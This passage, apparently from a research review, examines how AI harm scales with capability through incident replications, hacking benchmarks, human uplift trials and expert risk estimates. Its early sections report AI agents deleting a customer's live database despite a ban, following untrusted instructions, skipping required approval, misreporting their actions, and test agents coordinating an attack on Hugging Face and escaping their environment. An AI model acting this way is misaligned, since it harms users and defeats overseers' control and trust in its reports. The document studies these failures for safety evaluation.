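Most of these tests use invented situations, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) starts from real events. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find incident reports, check them against the most detailed source available, and rebuild the incidents offline. Nearly all of these rebuilt incidents, called replications, have a matched control that keeps the task but removes the hazard blamed in the report.

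In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had forbidden any changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the replication, an agent has to fix a bug in a small application, and if it runs the application's tests to check the fix, it wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. A program checks the records afterwards, because agents often misreport what they did. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the live database and in none of the 15 control runs.

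The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them, usually three times in each condition. The table gives the share of runs with harm and separates two of the causes. In one, an agent follows instructions in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page. In the other, it takes a high-impact action that would normally need someone's approval.

| Model | All incident runs | Untrusted instructions | Missing approval | All control runs |
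|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 7% | 32% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 0% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 44% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 28% | 43% | 0% |

Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18 percent, and differences between models only 2 percent. All five models did harm in 18 replications, some but not all did in 39, and none did in 51. Among these five models, the situation is a far better predictor of whether an agent will do harm than the choice of model.

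Differences between models account for 2 percent of the variance, but this does not prove that capability hardly matters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6-luna, a difference that any company choosing between them would care about. This difference accounts for little of the variance because the rates for individual replications range from zero to 100 percent. The models' share also depends on the cause of the incident. Rates range from 29 to 44 percent for missing approval and from zero to 28 percent for untrusted instructions.

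All five models were also current when the researchers tested them, so the range of capability was narrow, and the study does not place them on a capability scale. A wider range might well have raised the models' share. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did harm in 23 of the 51 replications in which none of the five did, without any change to the set-up. The researchers ran these models only on replications in which the main five had done no harm, so there is no overall rate for them to compare with that of the main five.

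A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12 percent of incident runs on 63 replications, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five models on the same 63. The other 45 replications are missing because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 30 and a set-up error removed 15. Together with the results for weaker models, this suggests that the harm rate on these tasks falls as models improve.

Tasks built from past mistakes probably make newer models look safer than they are. Developers can train a model to avoid publicised mistakes, and the tasks omit mistakes that only a more capable agent could make. The hardest incident to rebuild was one in which agents did something unusually advanced. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to contact one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wang and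 colleagues reproduced the first step with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Half of the agents lacked a key they needed, and 11 of those 35 asked for it on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. In the control, where the configuration listed a different service, none of 70 agents did. The researchers could not rebuild the escape from the test environment because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems.

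Small changes to the surroundings often had larger effects than a change of model. On the replications that each model failed most often, the five models did harm in 85 to 98 percent of runs. When the researchers added a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the others in at most 62 percent. In a separate set of runs, agents needed approval from a simulated user before acting, and none did harm. However, GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with the approval step (7 of 27, or 26 percent) than with no defence (94 of 234, or 40 percent).

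These rates come from simulations, and many reports leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful act. Another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and for only 6 of them did the two versions agree on whether the harm recurred. The researchers also ran ten replications in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Harm occurred in 3 of 30 runs with each product, all in the same replication. The comparison between incident and control runs is stronger evidence than the rates, because most flaws in a simulation would affect both.

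### A power law in the number of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a power law connected with harmful behaviour. The law describes how the most dangerous queries become more dangerous as the number of queries grows, so it concerns exposure rather than capability.

A model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may still answer it once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the harmful output its elicitation probability. Most queries have a very low one, but a few are much more dangerous, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The study found that, for large n,

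−ln Q(n) ≈ K · n^(−c)

where K and c are positive constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in a test. The table shows how this works with invented numbers, in which each tenfold increase in queries cuts −ln Q by a third (c is about 0.18).

| Number of queries (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
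| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries could use the first two rows to forecast the last two. The power law holds for the logarithm of the probability, so the probability rises by a smaller factor with each row, first 100-fold, then about 22-fold, then about 8-fold.

The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get the information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed that a transformed version of the probabilities followed a bell curve, were too low 72 percent of the time. The researchers also gave Claude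 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (a company's standing instructions for its assistant) and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking answers under the worst one. These forecasts were more accurate, but they covered multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

Heavy use can be dangerous even if each query carries little risk, because small chances add up, as with repeated attacks. If people send more queries to more capable models, the worst query those models receive will tend to be more dangerous, even if all the models have the same tendencies.

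Jones and colleagues tested several models but did not study how K and c change with capability, which a forecast for a more capable model would need to include. Their largest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, while companies' models answer billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when it fails, and people give a more capable model new kinds of work.

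## Tests of dangerous skills and trials with human users

A bad tendency does more damage in a model that has the skill to act on it, and testers measure that skill separately. They have the model attempt a safe imitation of a harmful task, often with the model's safeguards switched off, and record whether it succeeds. This measures what the model can do alone. It doesn't measure uplift (how much the model improves people's performance) or harm, which also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they need, and who is trying to stop them.

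A model's skill, the success of novices who use it, and the number of real break-ins can change independently. A model might complete 60 percent of simulated break-ins by itself, while novices succeed only 20 percent of the time with its help because they don't know what to ask. The number of real break-ins may not change at all if everyone who wants to break into companies already has methods that work.

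### The length of hacking tasks

Hacking skill has the best series of measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives successive models the same set of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the other times are expert guesses. AISI then calculates each model's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model is estimated to complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

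In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold rise each year. Leaving out any single model keeps the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a similar study with ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

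These trends over time can also be compared with a broader measure of capability. AISI calculates that METR's 80 percent horizon for general software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. If both trends held exactly, the hacking horizon would grow as the software horizon to the power 4.2/4.7, or about 0.9. This is a power law of sorts, but it only relates two skills that both grew exponentially over the same months.

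Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend in April 2026. AISI can't say by how much, because the test is too easy for both models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

Even these scores come from a test that limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so that AISI can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports work with the security company Irregular showing that testers need to allow many tokens to see what recent models can do. Newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so a low cap probably makes skill seem to rise more slowly than it does.

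### Did hacking skill jump in 2026?

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The April figures in the table come from Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, and the July figures come from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which cites a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart.

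| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April test) | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April test) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, an open Chinese model (July test) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models (July test) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, but the gains were more gradual when measured in steps. It got 38 percent further than Opus 4.6, and the leading models of July got another 30 percent further. Much of the apparent threshold therefore comes from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the chain-of-steps argument. Ten runs are also too few for precise comparisons. A model that completes the range a fifth of the time would still fail all ten runs in about 11 percent of tests. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that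 AISI found 2 completions in ten runs, while AISI's own later account reports 3.

Part of the jump remains when skill is measured on a finer scale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. At the pre-April rate of progress on AISI's measure, a seven-month lead would give Mythos Preview a time horizon a little under three times the expected one. That would be a large gain for a single release, but far smaller than a change from no skill to full skill.

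Releases also make progress look more abrupt than it is. An early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the version that Anthropic gave to its partners was well ahead. A newer version than the one in the table finished 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Outsiders who see a new model only every few months will see jumps in skill, even if skill rose steadily during training.

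Epoch AI found that the jump was in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. It was much less sure about a jump in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. The increase therefore reflects both the models' capability and how much they were used. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

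AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the sharpest result. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Measured as pass or fail, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent within one generation.

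Other tests of the same models show a much smaller difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tasks. FrontierCyber uses real software and devices with no planted flaws and sorts the challenges by how hard Irregular expected them to be. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the third set consists of short, well-defined exercises.

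| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short exercises: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Success roughly doubled on CyScenarioBench and rose 2.5-fold across all of FrontierCyber, from 34 to 86 of 226 challenges. A single hard range can therefore turn a moderate gain into a jump from 0 to 100 percent if its difficulty falls between the two models' abilities. Progress also looks gradual among the models that solved Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared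 with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The table also shows that a single exponent for "cyber skill" would be misleading. If we assume, only for the arithmetic, that GPT-6 Astra is twice as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the exponent for success would be about 2.2 on the easy FrontierCyber challenges, 1.1 on CyScenarioBench and close to 0 on evasion. No exponent could be calculated for the elite challenges. Even the order of difficulty is uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

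Evading detection may matter more in real attacks than in these ranges. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the Astra models can do.

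### Trials with people

A skill test of the model alone leaves out the person who would use it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial by RAND, an American research institute, that tested whether chatbots helped people with hacking exercises. Participants had leading models from August 2025 and eight hours to work on the harder exercises. AI had no statistically significant effect, and hardly anyone solved the harder exercises, even among those with some security background.

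The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

The jump from no clear effect to complete success in about eight months may not be a threshold in uplift, because the second round used both better models and a different setup, an agent that runs the commands itself instead of a chatbot that gives advice. The second round also had no human participants, so it measured what the agent could do, not what people did with it. To separate the two changes, RAND would have to run the 2025 models as agents or the 2026 models as chatbots.

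In biology, trials have found large effects on computer-based work and no clear effect in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of tasks that took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so a model's benchmark score would have overstated what novices could do with its help.

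*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes another study. In it, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for laboratory work with a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on the rate without AI. If 10 percent of people could write such a plan unaided, about 34 percent could with AI, and if 50 percent could unaided, about 82 percent could with AI.

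Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which people learn mostly by practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with such work in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without AI on five tasks that together modelled the stages of a longer procedure. According to CSIS, the trial had 153 participants and found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing several stages.

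That result does not rule out a real effect. Suppose the two groups are of equal size and 10 percent of the unaided group would succeed. A trial with 153 people would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect only if AI raised success to about 27 percent, and it would usually miss a doubling to 20 percent. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

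### Why these trials don't form a curve

Each of these trials gives at most one point on a curve of uplift against capability, and their tasks and participants differ too much for the points to be plotted together. Even the "internet only" comparison group changes over time, because search engines now use AI to answer questions.

Repeating a trial exactly would solve only part of the problem, because the results are imprecise. If researchers repeated the computer-based biology study with a later model and got an equally wide confidence interval in relative terms, the new estimate of uplift would have to be about twice the old one for the difference to be statistically significant. If the later model had four times the time horizon, the exponent would have a margin of error of about 0.5. It would then be hard to tell whether uplift was unchanged or grew as the square root of capability.

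No published trial appears to have measured uplift on a harmful task, with the same protocol, at three or more clearly separated levels of capability. The closest is the later of the two bioweapon-planning trials reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues. Uplift rose in the expected order, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic released all three models within about three months. The two trials' uplift figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also differed by more than the gap between that model and Sonnet 4. Merali's experiments covered a much wider range of models but did not include harmful tasks.

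Merali's design would suit this question better than a separate trial for each model generation. Researchers could randomly assign people to an old model, a newer one, the newest one or none, all in the same month. Every model would then be tested with the same pool of participants, scoring and comparison group. Such a trial would need several times as many people as the laboratory trial, and the older models would have to remain available.

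### Ladders and gates

Even a good curve for uplift would not show how harm rises with capability. CSIS explains the difference with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything that actor can use to get there, such as knowledge, money, equipment, materials and staff. AI can add rungs gradually, but the outcome stays out of reach until the ladder is tall enough. The height of a gate depends on how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not on how bad it would be.

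Actors differ in what they can already do. The same model may therefore leave a novice still unable to cause serious harm, enable a trained expert to do so, and add nothing for a government that already could. The risk depends heavily on how many people are close to having that ability.

Suppose ten people lack only one rung of the ladder, a hundred lack two and a thousand lack three. A system that supplies one rung lets ten people reach the top, one that supplies two lets 110 and one that supplies three lets 1,110. Each person faces a threshold, but the total grows almost exponentially, about tenfold with each rung. If everyone instead lacked exactly three rungs, nobody would reach the top until the system supplied the third, and then everyone would. Predicting how the total will grow therefore requires knowing how people are spread along the ladder as well as how fast AI adds rungs.

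Some steps in building a weapon require materials or equipment rather than information. CSIS notes that a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or uranium. If people lack a necessary material and nobody will sell it to them, none of them will succeed, however good the model's explanations become. But AI might speed up design or procurement for states that already have nuclear scientists and civilian facilities.

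Biology lies somewhere between nuclear weapons and hacking in how closely harm should follow AI's skill. In 2026, researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of the designs and found 16 that worked. They needed expert staff, specially adapted models and a lot of laboratory screening, so the work is better evidence of how much AI helps a well-equipped laboratory than of how much it helps a novice. Harm should follow skill most closely in hacking, where nearly every step is digital.

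### Why harm can stay flat while skill rises

Even in hacking, risk is only loosely tied to capability. The page summary of *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A criminal who already makes a living from stolen passwords has little use for a model that can find new software flaws. Better models would then affect the number of attacks more than the type.

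A lack of human motive does less to prevent attacks when a model acts without anyone wanting the attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Safeguards can make a public model less dangerous even as its underlying skill rises. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, so 8.5 and 41 percent got through. Multiplying these shares by each model's success rate on CyScenarioBench gives about 5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 11 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this rough calculation, an attempt to misuse the more skilled model is less than half as likely to succeed. However,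 the two tests use different requests, and a refused attacker can try again.

Companies also limit who can use their models. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest tier of its risk framework, and reserves a version that refuses fewer requests for approved security users. Such limits are less effective once anyone can download a model of similar skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking at the time of testing, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. If the gap stays this short, safeguards on closed models will delay misuse of a given skill by only months.

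Defenders can use the same skills. When a model finds a flaw for a software company and the company fixes it, the risk falls, even though a benchmark would count finding the flaw as a dangerous skill. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. According to CSIS, after OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

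People disagree about whether this keeps pace with attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because companies can't yet rely on autonomous systems to defend them. A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is.

The harm did lag for most of 2026. In late September, and again in early November, British officials had seen record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that later in November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Both accounts may be right, since AI-assisted attacks can grow quickly from a small base, or replace attacks that people would have made anyway, without changing the total much.

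The attackers behind this rise combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and the NCSC saw them exploit no new kinds of weakness. Their tools worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little, but were easy to detect. Standard precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The growth came from more attempts by models well short of the best, so plotting attacks against the leading model's skill would use the wrong variable.

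## Expert estimates of risk at stated levels of capability

Researchers ask experts to suppose that AI has reached a stated level of capability, and to estimate how likely a harm would then be or how much damage it would do. US nuclear regulators also use this method, called expert elicitation. AI researchers turn to it because they can't count the victims of an epidemic that hasn't happened, or run a trial in which a hostile state attacks real power stations with and without AI. Trials with human users also cover only existing systems, while people who want a risk curve mostly care about more capable ones. Jackson and colleagues regard expert elicitation as partly a way to make up for benchmarks that don't measure the inputs to risk models.

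Experts' answers are evidence of what they believe about risk. If fifty experts all expected risk to quadruple with each doubling of capability, their estimates would imply an exponent of 2, but actual risk could still grow linearly with capability.

### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

The organisation SaferAI first tried the method on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI has a 25 percent chance of getting malware (harmful software) to work against a large company. For each of five exercises from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the experts then estimated the group's chance if that exercise were the hardest its AI could solve. Their estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the AI of the time and 40 to 65 percent with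 AI that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

In December 2025, SaferAI extended this to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending deceptive emails to the most capable states conducting espionage. In each, the expected loss per year is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack in the model has to get through every step.

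Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in risk. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 8 percent and $250,000, the expected loss triples to $60 million, although no factor has risen by more than 60 percent.

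The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. They then chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each task, experts assumed that attackers had an AI able to do that task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Ten factors and five tasks made about 50 sets of estimates per scenario. The experts made their estimates, discussed them as a group, and then estimated again.

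This takes a lot of work, and few people know enough about both AI and hacking to do it. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

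A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly losses. The researchers compared three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and AI that can do every task in both benchmarks, which they call saturation. In seven of the nine scenarios, risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than with none, and the amateur email scenario had the largest increase. Risk rose again at saturation. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios.

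### Why two scenarios fell

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, risk was lower with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts wrote that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which may explain the lower risk.

The other possible reason is the way the model calculates averages. For a quantity such as damage, the average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the estimate without AI is $10 million, with a range from $1 million to $109 million. The average is then $25 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $10 million for attacks with AI but narrows the range to between $5 million and $15 million, the average, or expected damage, falls by 60 percent to $10 million. The researchers found that the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the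 ones they were given for the world without AI.

This quirk probably explains much of the fall, since a skilled attacker would stop using a tool that made attacks less effective. The two scenarios are therefore poor evidence that risk first falls and then rises as capability grows.

### How far the estimates depend on who gives them

For the ransom scenario, SaferAI had estimates from both humans and simulated experts. Their probabilities differed by an average of 6 percent or less, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, and in some cases the humans expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. If the same is true of the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated, the model understates their risk.

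The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder. Their probability estimates did not spread out, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1. The total risk implied by their answers had a heavier tail at each higher level of capability. The curve is therefore least certain at the highest levels, where people most want to use it.

Even the upward slope may partly come from how the researchers asked. In the human estimates, total risk rose with each harder task, but the experts saw all five tasks together, which may have prompted them to give rising numbers. One human expert gave the same answer for all five. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower figure for a harder task, which is inconsistent if an AI that can do the harder task can also do the easier one.

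The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not change what they do. SaferAI's researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the model is more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to strengthen first.

### Why a ranking of tasks gives no exponent

SaferAI's capability scale lists tasks in order of difficulty. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. Like the measures Lewis criticises, the list shows which tasks are harder but not how much harder they are. The table uses invented risks for three tasks and three ways of numbering the same ranking.

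| Hardest task the AI can do | Risk | Each step adds 1 | Each step doubles capability | Each step quadruples capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task B | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Task C | 40 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Risk is an exponential function of capability under the first set of numbers, a power law with an exponent of 1 under the second, and a power law with an exponent of 0.5 under the third. All three sets put the tasks in the right order, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one of them.

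Cybench does have a scale with a true zero, the time the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. This allows a rough estimate of the exponent for the malware study. Leading models of the time could reliably solve most exercises that had taken people up to 32 minutes, and the hardest exercise in the study had taken 330 minutes. Between those two times, the midpoint of the experts' range for the chance of success rises from 32.5 to 52.5 percent, which gives an exponent of about 0.2. But the chance of success without AI is already 25 percent. The part that AI adds rises from 7.5 to 27.5 percentage points, which gives an exponent of about 0.6, though the ends of the experts' ranges allow exponents from 0.2 to 0.9.

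These figures are beliefs about one step of an attack, and some exercises take people a long time only because they are tedious.

### Greenblatt's guesses about misalignment

Greenblatt estimates the risk from a different danger, misalignment. In the Redwood Research essay where he gives three reasons for risk to grow with capability, he guesses the total risk at three levels of capability, measured by how much a system speeds up AI research. The total includes disasters less severe than an AI takeover, and he expresses it as the chance of a takeover that would be equally bad.

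| What the system does for AI research | Risk, as an equivalent chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Makes it 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| Makes it 10 times as fast | 5% |
| Only just automates it fully | 25% |

The guesses are for "basically unmitigated" risk, meaning that the company makes no special effort against misalignment that isn't obvious but still takes measures that are useful for other reasons. They also assume that companies give the systems the access and permissions he thinks most likely, so both skill and exposure increase along the curve.

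Between the first two levels, research speed rises by a factor of 3.3 and risk by a factor of 20, which gives an exponent of ln 20/ln 3.3, or about 2.5. With the same exponent, another 3.3-fold rise in speed would multiply risk by 20 again, bringing it to 100 percent at a speed-up of about 33. Risk can't exceed 100 percent unless the expected outcome is worse than a takeover, so its growth must eventually slow. If the figures were simple probabilities, a power law in the cumulative hazard would keep risk below 100 percent. Its exponent would be almost the same, and it would give a risk of 65 percent at a 33-fold speed-up.

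Greenblatt doesn't say how much full automation would speed up research, so the third guess can't be used to locate the bend. The power law reaches 25 percent at a speed-up of about 19. If full automation made research 50 times as fast, the curve would already have bent below the power law, but if it made research only 12 times as fast, risk would be rising more steeply. An exponential through the first two guesses reaches 25 percent at a speed-up of about 14, so the three guesses could also fit an exponential.

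The exponent also depends on where the scale starts. A system that doesn't speed up research has a multiplier of 1, not 0. If capability is measured as the extra speed, the first two levels become 2 and 9, and the exponent falls from 2.5 to 2.0. The risk estimates are also one person's guesses, and Greenblatt calls them very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. Greenblatt has thought hard about the problem and expects risk to rise much faster than research speed, but these guesses are not evidence that it will.

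### Forecasts of epidemics

A much larger group has estimated the effect of AI on biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, first with no condition and then under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which conducted the study, reports the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

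| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The general forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row would stop people from getting round a model's refusals and would legally require companies that make DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. Taken at face value, the medians imply that these measures would cut the increase over the starting figure by about nine tenths, from 0.95 points to 0.1. The experts therefore expect policy to matter nearly as much as capability, and risk to rise very little with capability if governments and companies act in time.

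The experts' median estimate is five times higher if AI matches the virologists, but this doesn't reveal the shape of the curve, because any rising curve with two adjustable constants can pass through two points. The exponent of a power law is also unknown, because the study didn't measure the gain in capability. The exponent would be 2.3 if an AI that matches the virologists is twice as capable as the AI the experts had in mind for their first estimate, and 0.7 if it is ten times as capable. That first estimate is for 2028 with whatever AI each expert expected by then, not for a world without AI.

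Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in April 2025. Experts who stood by their answers should then have raised their risk estimate most of the way from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. They might instead have concluded that a test AI passed so early was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought, and lowered the 1.5 percent. The study's figures don't show which they would have done.

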